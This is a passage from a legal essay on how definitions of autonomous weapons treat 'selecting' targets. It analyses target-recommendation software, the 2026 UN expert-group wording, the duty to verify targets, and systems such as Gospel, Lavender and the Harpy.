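On the inclusive reading, the launcher software selects when it matches objects with the profile and when it shortens the list, and the officer selects when approving a strike. This is probably the most natural description of what happened. But it makes "select" less useful for distinguishing one system from another, because almost any software that searches for targets does some selecting.

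Sari accepts this consequence and focuses instead on which selection tasks people perform before they activate a weapon and which they leave to the system. This approach works well for the Harpy but less well for recommendation software, which searches for and matches targets before anyone launches the aircraft. Sari assumes that people define the class of targets before activation, but in the launcher case a machine also does much of the work of finding individual targets before activation.

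The Chair's background paper on critical functions, which Reaching Critical Will lists under 5 September 2025, has a similar difficulty. It distinguishes identification during development, before activation, from identification after activation, and it puts matching objects with a general profile in the second period. The launcher software fits neither period, because it is already in use but no weapon has been activated. An instrument that covered only what a weapon does after activation could miss most of the automated work in the launcher case. It would need to address separately how people obtained the target they gave to the weapon.

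### The 2026 outcomes

The group's September report kept the three verbs and joined them with "and". As EJIL: Talk! quotes it, paragraph 25 describes weapons and technological components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must be one that "results in loss of life", without intervention by a human operating the system. "Operating together" replaced the earlier requirement that the components be "functionally integrated".

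Many delegations wanted wording close to "capable". On 1 September, Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium supported keeping the word "can". Israel preferred to describe components that operate together *to* identify, select and engage, because this tied the components more clearly to those functions. The difference matters for a targeting network with an automatic setting that officers never use. The network is capable of acting without them, but a state could argue that its components don't operate together to do so.

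The reference to loss of life followed a dispute over whether to add "with lethal force". Israel and Greece supported the addition, while Belgium and Denmark warned that it could exclude weapons that should be covered.

The agreed description also leaves room for states to argue again that selecting includes identifying. In another automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye says it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and, under paragraph 25C, without prejudice to future understandings. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

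On 21 November 2026, the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave states a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the mandate leaves the instrument's content and legal status open, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and states removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

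## Whether recommendation software is part of a weapon system

The ICRC, the United States and the UN expert group disagree about what it means for a machine to select a target, but all three define autonomous weapons as a kind of weapon system. Software that isn't part of a weapon system therefore falls outside their definitions, even if it selects targets.

The weapon-system condition matters more when the rest of a definition is broad. S. 4697, a Senate bill in the U.S. Congress, would define an autonomous weapon as "a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. Because of the "or", a weapon system that can only identify targets would meet this definition. The launcher software clearly identifies targets, so whether the bill covers it depends almost entirely on whether it is part of a weapon system.

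### What armed forces mean by "weapon" and "weapon system"

None of the main treaties on the law of war defines "weapon" in general, but Sari found that national manuals and guidance agree closely on the meaning. Australia's 2024 guide to reviewing new weapons defines a weapon as any arms, munition or device designed or intended to injure or kill people, or to damage, destroy or neutralize objects. US Army Regulation 27-53, which governs the Army's legal reviews of weapons, has almost the same definition.

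The Australian guide adds that the device may be "tangible or intangible", so a program can be a weapon. Malicious code that makes a pump destroy itself would probably qualify. The launcher software doesn't, because it only produces a list, which causes no damage unless someone acts on it.

It makes more sense to reserve "weapon" for the thing that does the damage, which in the launcher case is the bomb. One could argue that the software is also a device intended to cause damage, because the army bought it so that launchers would be destroyed. But the army bought its maps and binoculars for similar reasons, and if an intention to contribute to damage were enough, the definition would cover most of what an army owns.

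A weapon system includes more than the weapon. The US Army regulation adds "those components required for its operation", and Australian and Danish guidance add the equipment, materials and delivery mechanisms that a weapon needs to function as intended. French doctrine is looser, describing interconnected equipment "linked by functional dependencies or the integration of different technologies". Sari summarizes a weapon system as a weapon and other components that directly enable it to work, such as sensors, launchers, computers and communications links.

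These definitions allow disagreement even about large hardware. The handbook shared by the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard excludes platforms that launch or deliver weapons, while Swiss rules extend weapons reviews to platforms that can deploy them. One country might therefore count the aircraft in the launcher case as part of a weapon system while another does not.

The word "required" is also harder to apply to software than to a fuse. A guided bomb needs coordinates, but a scout with a radio could supply them instead of the software. The software is therefore required only if the weapon system includes more than the bomb and its guidance equipment, as with a network that the army built to find and destroy mobile launchers within minutes, which can't work without the software. The Australian and Danish phrase "as intended" somewhat supports this broader definition when an army buys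 the software and the weapon as one package, because the intended function then includes searching for targets.

### The argument for leaving the software out

The usual argument is that recommendation software has no physical effects of its own, because someone has to act on its output before any force is used. It is therefore neither a weapon nor part of the weapon system that a person later chooses to use. On this argument, the software can do some of the selecting and still be neither, and Sari accepts that decision-support systems perform several target selection functions, from detection to prioritization.

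In the Lieber Institute article, Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools a little differently, by the weapons' capacity to select a target without human intervention. This is hard to reconcile with the view that decision-support tools already do some of the selecting. The tools' lack of physical effects is the stronger ground for the distinction, because it holds whatever "select" means.

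A human decision between a component and the use of force, however, doesn't normally remove the component from the weapon system. In a missile battery, a radar finds aircraft, a computer ranks them by threat, and the crew decides on every launch. The crew's decision is a good reason to deny that the battery is autonomous, but the radar and the computer are still parts of it. Under US policy, too, a semi-autonomous *weapon system* may identify potential targets and cue them to an operator who makes the decision.

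The battery's computer differs from the launcher software in how it is connected to the weapon. "Decision support" describes a role that software plays, and a program can stop playing that role without any change to its code. Sari counts Lattice, a product of the US company Anduril, as decision support because it combines sensor data into a shared picture of the battlefield. In a footnote, Sari quotes Anduril's description of the platform as integrating thousands of "sensors and effectors". "Effectors" is the industry's term for weapons and other equipment that acts on a target. An installation of Lattice that only displays the picture fits Sari's description much better than one that also passes instructions to weapons.

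### The argument for counting it in

The June 2026 version of the UN rolling text describes a combination of weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Sari reads this as making explicit that the weapon, the other components, or both may perform the critical functions. For example, a server could identify and select a target, and a drone many kilometres away could engage it.

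This wording weakens the objection that recommendation software applies no force. Most components of an autonomous weapon apply no force. The signature library in a Harpy only stores data, and it would still be part of an autonomous weapon if the munition consulted it over a radio link. Sari doesn't conclude that recommendation software is part of a weapon, but others could use the wording to argue that it is.

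The draft never defined functional integration, and its word order changed between versions. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, so the weapon had to be integrated with everything else. In the June version, "functionally integrated" applied only to the components. Read literally, that wording would cover a detector, a ranking program and a database that pass data to one another, even if their only connection to a weapon was a telephone call. The drafters may not have intended any change.

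A workable interpretation is that two components are functionally integrated when the output of one directly drives the operation of the other. A link that loads coordinates into a drone's guidance computer would meet this test, but an email to an analyst would not. Supplying useful information can't be enough, because a weather forecast would then count as a component of every aircraft whose crew read it.

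In September the group replaced the phrase with "operating together". Israel and South Africa both liked the change, but for nearly opposite reasons, according to the automatic United Nations transcript of 1 September. Israel said it addressed several of its concerns about the ambiguity and potentially broad scope of the old phrase. South Africa supported it because it covers functions carried out in conjunction with, or as part of, a broader set of systems. The new phrase isn't obviously narrower, since in ordinary English a spotter's radio and a howitzer operate together.

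Some proposals would make the connection between the software and the weapon irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) defines AI-enabled autonomous weapons by the involvement of AI in "targeting, advising, or decision-making". Read literally, "advising" would cover the launcher software even if an analyst delivered its list on paper. An advantage is that nobody could escape the definition by disconnecting the software from the launcher. But it makes "autonomous" a misleading label, because software can advise an officer who makes every decision.

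Sari also cites Mustafa Can Sati's 2026 doctoral thesis at Maastricht for "a different view" of the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, but does not give Sati's reasons. The thesis deals with military AI technologies in general and is subtitled "Re-evaluation Of Fundamental Principles" (Maastricht University, *PhD defence Mustafa Can Sati*). In an earlier article, *The Attributability of Combatant Status to Military AI Technologies* (2023), Sati argued that even the most independent military AI cannot have the legal status of a combatant, and noted that its human-like performance may lead people to compare it with a human combatant rather than with other means of warfare. "Means of warfare" is a wider category than weapons, and someone who puts all military AI in it has less reason to care whether a program applies force directly. The thesis may reach its conclusion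 this way, but that is only a guess, since the article is about combatants and not about where weapon systems end.

Klaudia Klonowska, who studies how people use decision-support systems in war, takes a position between the two. According to the Asser Institute's *Shifting the narrative not weapons but technologies of warfare*, she argues that a choice of technology can influence an armed force's offensive capability as much as a choice of weapon, and that the debate should cover technologies that are not weapons. Existing law leaves some room for this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a government could review the launcher software as a means or method even if it was not part of a weapon system. Consistent reviews of this kind would reduce the need to stretch the definition of a weapon.

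### One chain, connected in three ways

Suppose an army runs the same launcher software in three headquarters. The software produces the same list of eleven objects in each, and only the connection between the list and the weapon differs.

At the first headquarters, an analyst reads the list, compares the top entry with other reports and writes a separate order, which an aircraft crew receives like any other. The software is not a component of the weapon system here, because a person has turned its output into a new message and so no equipment depends on that output. The bomb would work just as well if the order came from a scout's report. A careless analyst might only relay the coordinates without checking them, but could still correct or omit the entry. It would be odd for the boundaries of a weapon system to depend on how attentive the analyst is.

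The second headquarters has replaced the written order with a button. When an officer approves an entry, the software sends the target's coordinates to an armed drone, which flies there and attacks. This link makes the software a component of the weapon system, because its output is now the drone's input. The arrangement clearly fits the French description of interconnected equipment. It also fits the US Army's description, at least if the drone can receive targets only from the software. If a crew can also type in coordinates by hand, it is harder to say that the software is "required".

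The program that found the launcher is guiding the weapon, whoever sold it. The officer approved the coordinates but didn't work them out, and if the program put the launcher 200 metres too far east, the drone will attack the wrong place. A manufacturer's argument that the program is a separate product, and that only the module that transmits the coordinates is a component, is therefore unconvincing. The case for counting the part that only ranks the list as a component is weaker, because the officer can ignore the ranking and the drone never receives it.

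Being part of the weapon system doesn't make the software, or the whole arrangement, an autonomous weapon. A 2025 US working paper quoted by Sari says an autonomous weapon can "initiate and execute all actions necessary to engage the target" after activation. Here the officer initiates the attack that the drone and the software execute. If the officer's approval counts as selecting the target, the arrangement is semi-autonomous under US policy, and the directive's rules for weapon systems apply to the software, which they didn't at the first headquarters.

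Software classed as decision support can still be connected to weapons. The legal magazine *JUSTICE* groups Fire Weaver, made by the Israeli company Rafael, with decision-support systems, but describes it as linking intelligence from sensors to deployed weapons and choosing the best shooter by location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition. If a person approves each target, Fire Weaver resembles the second headquarters. Picking the shooter is a choice about the means of attack, so it doesn't by itself amount to selecting a target.

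The second headquarters is harder to classify under the UN description than under US policy because the UN description depends on what a system is capable of, as the chair explained in the United Nations transcript of 4 September. If an administrator can switch off the approval step in a menu, the network can attack without approval. If engineers would have to rewrite and retest the software, it is more natural to say that they could build a system with that capability than that the network already has it. Neither the description nor the chair's explanation specifies how much modification separates the two cases. An army that wants to stay outside the description would do better with a drone that cannot release its weapon without a code held by the officer than with a tick-box in the software.

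At the third headquarters, the top entry goes to the drone unless someone objects within 30 seconds. The data link is unchanged, so the software is no more a component than before. But the software and the drone together now initiate the attack as well as execute it, so the whole chain is an autonomous weapon, although the software sold on its own still isn't one. A human intervenes only in the strikes that an objection stops, so the strikes that go ahead have had no human intervention.

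The army could argue that an officer who looks at an entry and lets the timer run out has determined the specific target, which would take the strike outside the UN description. An attentive officer may have decided, but the drone would have attacked the same object if the officer had left the room. The chair's explanation also counts against the argument, because it limits the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" to groups that the personnel "have themselves determined". Under that explanation, the description still covers a system that determines for itself which members of a class to engage.

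The commander at the first headquarters could get much the same result without any data link by giving crews a standing order to bomb whatever object is at the top of the list each hour. People would carry the message, fly the aircraft and release the bomb, but none of them would decide which object to attack. The software would still be outside the weapon system, because people are not "technological components". The crew's part in the attack would also make it difficult to call the arrangement autonomous under any of the definitions.

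## When approving a nominated target amounts to selecting it

Under US policy, the drone network at the second headquarters is semi-autonomous only if the officer's approval counts as selecting the target. The final-decision reading also depends on this. But the log may look the same whether the officer approved the target carefully or carelessly.

Under a formal test, an officer selects a target by approving it with the authority to do so, whereas a substantive test requires the officer to actually choose it.

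### A signature or a choice

Anyone with the records can apply the formal test. A log entry shows who approved which object, when, and under what authority, so two inspectors who read it should reach the same conclusion without guessing what the officer was thinking. A government can also apply the test before it buys a system, by checking whether the system can release a weapon without a recorded approval.

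The formal test fits the way headquarters already work. In NATO's deliberate cycle, the commander approves a prioritized list, and Sari writes that command takes responsibility for the earlier checks at that point. A commander who approves 40 targets relies on staff to have studied the photographs. Citing Merel Ekelhof, who has written about targeting in practice, Sari notes that many people typically share the work of complying with the rules. A supporter of the formal test can ask why an officer may not rely on software in the same way.

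The comparison leaves out the people who handle a target before anyone approves it. When a commander signs a list that intelligence officers and lawyers have examined, people have chosen each target even if the commander has not. But an officer who signs a list straight from the launcher software is the only person who could have chosen any of the targets. A sensible substantive test would therefore consider everyone who handled the target, not just the person who signed.

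The best argument for the substantive test is that a signature alone can't satisfy it. Choosing something involves preferring it to an alternative for some reason, even if the only alternative is to leave the object alone. One way to apply the test is to ask whether the officer would have refused if the photograph had plainly shown a crane lorry. If the officer would have approved the entry whatever the photograph showed, the approval wasn't based on anything about the target.

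Both ideas appeared in the UN talks in 2026. Israel came close to the formal test when it argued that once personnel have determined a specific target, a human has already made "the critical targeting judgment" (United Nations transcript, 1 September). It didn't explain how much thought determining a target takes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, was closer to the substantive test. It told the March session that the central theme of the talks had been how to protect the "quality and substance" of human decisions and control (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

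At the same session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reports that many delegations thought this too weak. An officer who sincerely trusts the software and approves its first entry in seconds has arguably acted in good faith, though it would be harder to say that the officer took care. Such an approval might therefore satisfy part of the US wording while failing the substantive test.

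The substantive test is much harder to apply. It depends partly on the officer's reasoning, which inspectors cannot observe directly, and officers who know that inspectors will look for reasons can learn to record some that did not guide their decision. Whether the officer chose the target can also change from one strike to the next, which makes it difficult to classify the system in advance.

### The rubber-stamp objection and a reply

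At the third headquarters, the drone attacks unless someone objects within 30 seconds. Suppose the army replaces the timer with a button, and a junior officer presses it for every entry as it appears. The drone would attack the same objects as before, at almost the same times, but the army could claim that the system is no longer an autonomous weapon.

Sari, citing the chair's summary of the March 2026 session, connects this rubber-stamp objection with the word "and" in the UN description. If selecting means giving final approval, a person who approves whatever the machine proposes performs one of the three functions that the system must perform by itself. The system therefore falls outside the description, although the machine still does all the finding, classifying and ranking.

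One reply is that the objection confuses a badly used weapon with a different kind of weapon. An officer who approves targets without checking them breaches the duty to verify targets, and the remedy is to enforce that duty. A soldier who shoots at a figure in the dark without trying to identify it may breach the same duty, but nobody would call the rifle autonomous. The chair's statement of 4 September 2026, in the United Nations transcript, partly supports this reply. If the description depends on what a system can do, an officer's carelessness doesn't change whether the system fits it, because carelessness gives the system no new capability.

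Whether the reply works depends largely on what the duty requires of the person who approves the target.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide ..." to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the protocol does not prohibit attacking it. Sari notes that the rule is also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

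At the conference that drafted the protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought only high commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most states now take a wider view. The British manual extends responsibility to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, if they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack.

That criterion creates a problem for an army whose officer approves targets without checking them. If the officer was free to refuse the target, the officer had discretion and therefore had to verify the target. If the officer was not free to refuse, the duty falls on whoever set up the arrangement, but the army can hardly keep saying that the officer selected the target.

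Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the object legally, and individuating the target, which means confirming that the object under attack is the one people verified. Sari uses these elements to divide the work between people and autonomous weapons. The table applies the elements to the launcher software.

| Element | What the software can supply | What the approver still has to do |
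|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Images, intercepts and locations | Notice what is missing and ask for it |
| Assessing reliability | A match score and comparisons between sources | Judge whether to trust them in this case |
| Legal characterization | A label that bears on the question | Conclude that the object is a lawful target |
| Individuating the target | Coordinates, a track and fresh images | Make sure that a final check takes place before the strike |

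The software does most of the first task. The approving officer must recognize when the evidence is too weak, for example when a launcher's entry is based on a single blurred picture taken two hours ago. What more the officer must do then depends on what is feasible. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider the reconnaissance available, the quality of the information they have and the risk to their own forces of collecting more.

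Checking reliability is harder to leave to the software. The US law of war manual lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among feasible precautions, and Denmark's manual states a preference for several independent types of evidence. A match score can't replace that review, because it measures how well an object fits the profile, not whether the profile works in this district. Sari points out that a system with a learned profile matches proxies for the legally relevant features, so its reliability depends on how closely the proxies correspond to those features. An officer can't test this in a few minutes, so the army has to test it beforehand and tell the officer how often the software is wrong and in what conditions.

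An accurate label of "rocket launcher" nearly settles whether a target is a military objective, but "headquarters" is less conclusive. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Even if the software labelled the building correctly last week, the officer has to establish whether it is still a military objective today.

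Individuation shows why a signature can't complete the duty. After the officer approves a strike on a launcher, the launcher may drive away and a lorry may park in the same place, so a strike on the approved coordinates would hit the wrong target. According to Sari, the duty continues until the attack, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting something on an approved list does not discharge it. Somebody must arrange a last check, but the officer doesn't have to make it personally. An aircraft crew can do it, or perhaps a seeker that compares a new image with the old one.

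#### How sure the officer has to be

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari's survey of national manuals finds that Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger of a mistake.

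Suppose that 18 of the 20 objects on the ranked list are launchers and two are lorries, and that the officer knows the error rate but not which entries are wrong. Each entry has a 90% chance of being a launcher, which passes the Norwegian threshold before the officer has looked at any photographs. The officer still can't approve the list unseen, because the law also requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the targets. That includes looking at the photographs if doing so takes a few minutes and the launchers aren't about to fire.

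International courts have examined the evidence behind attacks. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the defence could not rely on merely asserting that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. They would presumably have given no more weight to a signed approval that lacked such intelligence.

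The substantive test is stricter than the one in *Karadžić*, where the appeals judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. An officer who approved a well-supported target without opening the file might pass the *Karadžić* test, because the available information would have justified the belief. The substantive test also requires the officer to have used that information.

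#### Whether a person has to do the verifying

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine, although machines may carry out technical tasks. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues instead that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgment, and that autonomous systems may one day perform the analysis as well as people or better. Sari also finds nothing in the verification rule that reserves the activities it covers for humans.

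Sari adds that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. But if the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would far outweigh the added protection for civilians, a sufficiently capable machine may do all four tasks.

Both authors are mainly concerned with weapons that find their own targets after launch, when nobody can examine the object in advance. Recommendation software nominates an object before the attack, and a person has the job of deciding on it, so it will usually be feasible for that person to check the object first. The exception is extreme urgency, such as when a launcher is about to fire and the officer has 20 seconds to stop it.

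### How far the reply succeeds

The reply is right about ordinary carelessness, and there is a strong case for leaving an individual officer's lapse to the law on verification. If classification depended on how carefully officers worked, the same network could be an autonomous weapon on one shift and not on the next. No government could review such a weapon before buying it, and no treaty could list the rules that apply to it.

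This reply is less convincing when the software is very accurate. On Sari's view, a capable machine may sometimes do all the verifying, so an officer who approves a target without looking may break no rule. The system would then fall outside the definition because a person approves its targets, even though that person contributes nothing. On the ICRC's view, the officer would still have failed to make a judgment that the law reserves for people. The reply therefore suits those who share the ICRC's view of human judgment better than those who share Jensen's.

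The verification duty and the definition also serve different purposes. A court enforcing the duty examines one attack, usually afterwards, and considers what was feasible at the time. The definition determines which systems must meet rules on design, testing and use before any attack. Relying on the duty alone would leave a badly designed system in service until somebody could prove that a particular officer had broken the law with it.

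The legal basis also varies somewhat between states. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that the text's mandatory wording applies to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It added that accepting the wording did not mean recognizing it as settled customary law. Türkiye's statement doesn't remove the customary duty to verify targets, but it suggests that states may disagree about exactly what that duty requires.

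An army also has some control over what is feasible. If its system gives officers four seconds per target, an officer who spends all four looking at the picture may have done everything feasible in that time. The people who designed the procedure can less easily make that defence, because they also planned the attacks. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. A commander who adopts a procedure that leaves no time to check has arguably failed in this duty, whatever the individual officers do.

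Comparing careless approval to a carelessly fired rifle is misleading when the system's design makes approval worthless. Suppose the screen shows only an entry number, and the officer has to press the button within four seconds. Even a conscientious officer could not assess the target under those conditions, so the fault lies in the system. A soldier with a rifle, by contrast, could have looked before firing.

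The objection shows only that final approval is a poor definition of selection if a bare signature counts as approval. The substantive test solves that problem, since the junior officer who presses the button hasn't chosen anything. But like Sari's broad meaning of "select", the test doesn't bring the system back within the UN description, because pressing the button still looks like human intervention.

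Defining "intervention" would therefore help more than continuing to adjust "select". The ICRC's 2024 proposal to disregard human inputs that do not materially affect selection or engagement would directly address the four-second button. A system would remain outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if its officers could materially affect selection or engagement, even if one of them failed to do so on a particular day.

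Careful testing and strict limits on where a system may operate can't turn a hurried approval into a choice of target, because they don't pick out any particular launcher. They may well make up for a hurried approval when it comes to human control, however. In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the United Kingdom argued that such control comes from the "cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" during a weapon's development and use.

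### How much of the narrowing the officers do

The hypothetical pipeline roughly illustrates how little may be left for people to decide. Software cuts 10,000 objects to 20, a 500-fold reduction, and officers then halve the 20 to 10.

If one simply counts the objects removed, the officers' part almost disappears, because they remove only 10 out of 9,990. A logarithmic scale is fairer to them. It gives the same credit for the same proportional cut, so halving a list of 20 counts as much as halving a field of 10,000. On this scale the software's share is

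log 500 ÷ log 1,000 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90%. Getting from 10,000 objects to 10 takes roughly ten halvings, of which the software does nine and the officers do one. The final-decision reading nevertheless credits the officers with the whole selection.

This is an illustration, not a legal test. None of the definitions refers to a share of the narrowing, and the figure changes with the starting point. If the count begins with the 500 objects that the software labelled military, the software's share falls to about 82%. If the district also contains 90,000 boulders that the software detects and discards, its share rises to about 92%, although rejecting boulders is not a concern. An officer who studies all 20 entries and approves them all because there is good reason to attack each one has plainly made 20 decisions, even though the officer's share of the narrowing is zero.

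The share of entries an officer rejects also doesn't show how well the officer checked them. Suppose again that two of the 20 objects are lorries, and that two officers each reject ten entries. The first rejects entries at random and will leave, on average, one lorry among the ten approved targets. The second verifies every entry, removes both lorries, and rejects eight launchers for other reasons, such as civilians nearby or a shortage of aircraft.

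An army therefore can't prove that its officers are choosing targets by showing that they reject half of them. One good result doesn't prove it either, because rejecting half the list at random removes both lorries about 24% of the time. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, because a perfect checker with enough aircraft and no civilians near the targets might reject only the two lorries, or 10% of the list.

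Exercises could provide better evidence. Trainers might hide ten decoys in a series of lists and see which ones the officers reject. An officer who decided each entry by coin toss would have about one chance in a thousand of rejecting all ten. Examining the evidence should give far better results, unless nothing in the available evidence would expose the decoys.

### Conditions for a real choice

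Unlike an officer who rejects nominations at random, an officer who verifies them can tell a lorry from a launcher and acts on the difference. Inspectors can check whether the officer had the means to make this distinction and act on it, though they can't observe the officer's thinking.

The officer needs access to the evidence behind each entry. A lorry and a launcher that both score 0.93 look identical in a table, so the officer can't detect a mistake from the score. The photographs might reveal it, especially together with the original reports, any report that contradicts the label, and the software's record in similar terrain. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, the ICRC said that the design and use of AI systems in attacks, including decision-support systems, "must enable combatants to make these judgements" about distinction, proportionality and precautions. An inspector can check whether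 the software displays this material and use a log to check whether the officer opened it.

Review time has become a prominent concern, partly because of the times reported in Gaza. Whether officers have enough time depends on how many entries they must check and how hard each is to check. If a proper check takes six minutes, one officer can check ten entries in an hour. If the software supplies 20 an hour, the officer must either leave half of them aside or approve some unchecked. A second officer would solve this problem, but faster software would make it worse. Automation bias can undermine even an unhurried review, and Sari cites a 2026 article by Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo on this risk in AI-supported targeting.

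The officer must also be able to reject an entry in practice, not just under the rules. Officers will feel some pressure to approve if they must justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, or if their superiors count the strikes approved per shift. An inspector could look at what happens after a refusal. If the same object returns to the top of the list an hour later, with no new evidence, and a different officer approves it, the first refusal had little effect.

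It is more debatable whether the officer also needs the power to add targets. A diner ordering from a menu can't add dishes to it, and Scharre and Horowitz's fighter pilot can attack only the aircraft that the radar detects. It would be too strict to say that neither of them makes a choice.

An officer's power to add targets matters more as the machine's list gets shorter. If the list shows only one launcher, the officer can choose another only by looking below the cut-off or by putting forward an object that a scout has reported. The officer may also need this power to make the comparison between launchers that Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires, because the launcher that could be attacked with less danger to civilians may be missing from the list.

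An officer who has the evidence, time to review it and the power to refuse can choose a target from the list. An officer who can also add to the list has more influence over which targets are considered, and so has a better claim to have made the selection as a whole. Either officer could still approve a target without examining the evidence.

That limitation matters less for classifying a system, because the conditions depend mostly on the software, the number of staff and the written procedures, which a reviewer can examine before the first strike. If these make an informed refusal impossible, there is good reason to treat the officer's approval as no intervention. If they allow one but the officer approves the target without checking it, the officer has probably breached the verification duty, but the weapon's classification does not change.

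## How specific systems are classified under each reading

The table applies the three readings of "select" and the three official definitions to six systems. A "yes" in the selection columns means the machine does at least part of the selecting. A "yes" in the last three columns means the whole arrangement, used as the row describes, is an autonomous weapon under that definition. One drone has three rows because its classification depends on the order its operator gives.

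| System | Broad reading | Successive-choices reading | Final-decision reading | ICRC | US | UN, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel (suggests sites) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lavender (reported to mark people) | Yes | Yes | No, if the approval was a choice | No | No | No |
| Drone, operator approves each target | Yes | If it filters or ranks | No | No | Semi-autonomous | No |
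| Same drone, operator approves one group | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Same drone, operator approves an area or a class | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System that fires unless a person vetoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire-and-forget missile at a chosen target | In part | No | No | No | Semi-autonomous | No |

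### Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites for Israel's air force to attack. Sari, drawing on press reports, says it might check that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war and that forces attacked half of them (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh 2023, in the *Guardian*). Before that, the army had produced about 50 targets in Gaza a year.

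The Gospel selects targets on the broad reading, because it searches for sites and identifies them. It also selects on the successive-choices reading, because it suggests some sites and passes over others, although the earlier step of matching a telephone to an address only produces information. It doesn't select on the final-decision reading, because an officer still has to decide whether to strike. Kochavi's figure that half of the targets were attacked is weak evidence about how carefully officers decided, since a shortage of aircraft would also leave targets unattacked.

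The Israeli military has said it aims for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification of the target. This suggests that a person is supposed to identify each target separately, which would make the approval a real choice. But a match can come about either because engineers improve the software until it agrees with careful analysts or because analysts get used to agreeing with the software. Sari also cites Dorsey and Bo on the limits of corroboration by algorithm. In the telephone example, the data may agree perfectly about where the telephone is without showing that anyone uses the building for military purposes.

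None of the three definitions makes the Gospel an autonomous weapon, because the system applies no force and people decide on the strikes. The UN answer is a little less secure under the September 2026 wording, "operating together", than under the June wording, "functionally integrated". The chair said that the two phrases mean the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because in a networked force the machines that find, confirm and attack a target can change from one strike to the next. If an army fed the Gospel's suggestions into a network that also contained an autonomous weapon, the Gospel could become a component of that weapon, though it would not be an autonomous weapon by itself.

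Lavender reportedly marks people instead of places. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that the system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. The officers said that the army knew about 10% of the markings were wrong, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man.

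The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts lead to different answers on selection. A database that analysts search for information about people they already suspect doesn't select anyone on the successive-choices reading, and on the broad reading it does only some of the identifying. The "yes" entries in the table follow Abraham's account, in which the software rates a whole population and marks those above a cut-off. An officer reportedly set the cut-off and could move it, so a defender of the system could say that the officer made the choice. But the officer decided roughly how many people the system would mark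 without knowing who they would be.

The reported review time matters most on the final-decision reading. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 26 eight-hour shifts. At six minutes each, it would take more than 460. If 10% of the markings were wrong, about 3,700 of the people were not militants, and checking for a man's voice or name would catch only the mistakes that involved women. A reviewer who made only that check authorized the target but, on the substantive test, didn't choose it. It is then hard to say that anyone selected that person in the final-decision sense, because the software didn't decide to attack and the reviewer's decision wasn't based on anything that distinguished a militant from another man.

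Even on Abraham's account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people still planned the strikes, chose the bombs and flew the aircraft. The ICRC proposes disregarding human inputs that don't materially affect selection or engagement. That might exclude the reviewer's click, but it would not exclude the pilot's role, since there would be no engagement without the pilot.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, because a person's legal status can change quickly and a general profile is a poor guide to it. A system that marks people by profile raises much the same concern, but the prohibition would not cover it as long as humans carried out the attacks.

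### One drone under three kinds of order

Suppose a drone can find vehicles, match them with a profile, show them to an operator and attack them. It can also attack without showing them to anyone if its operator authorizes it to.

When the operator approves each target, the drone selects on the broad reading because it did the searching and identifying. On the successive-choices reading, the classification depends on what the drone shows the operator. If it outlines every vehicle in view, it has only gathered information. If it outlines only the vehicles that score above 0.8, or ranks the vehicles, it has advanced some candidates over others. On the final-decision reading, only the operator selects.

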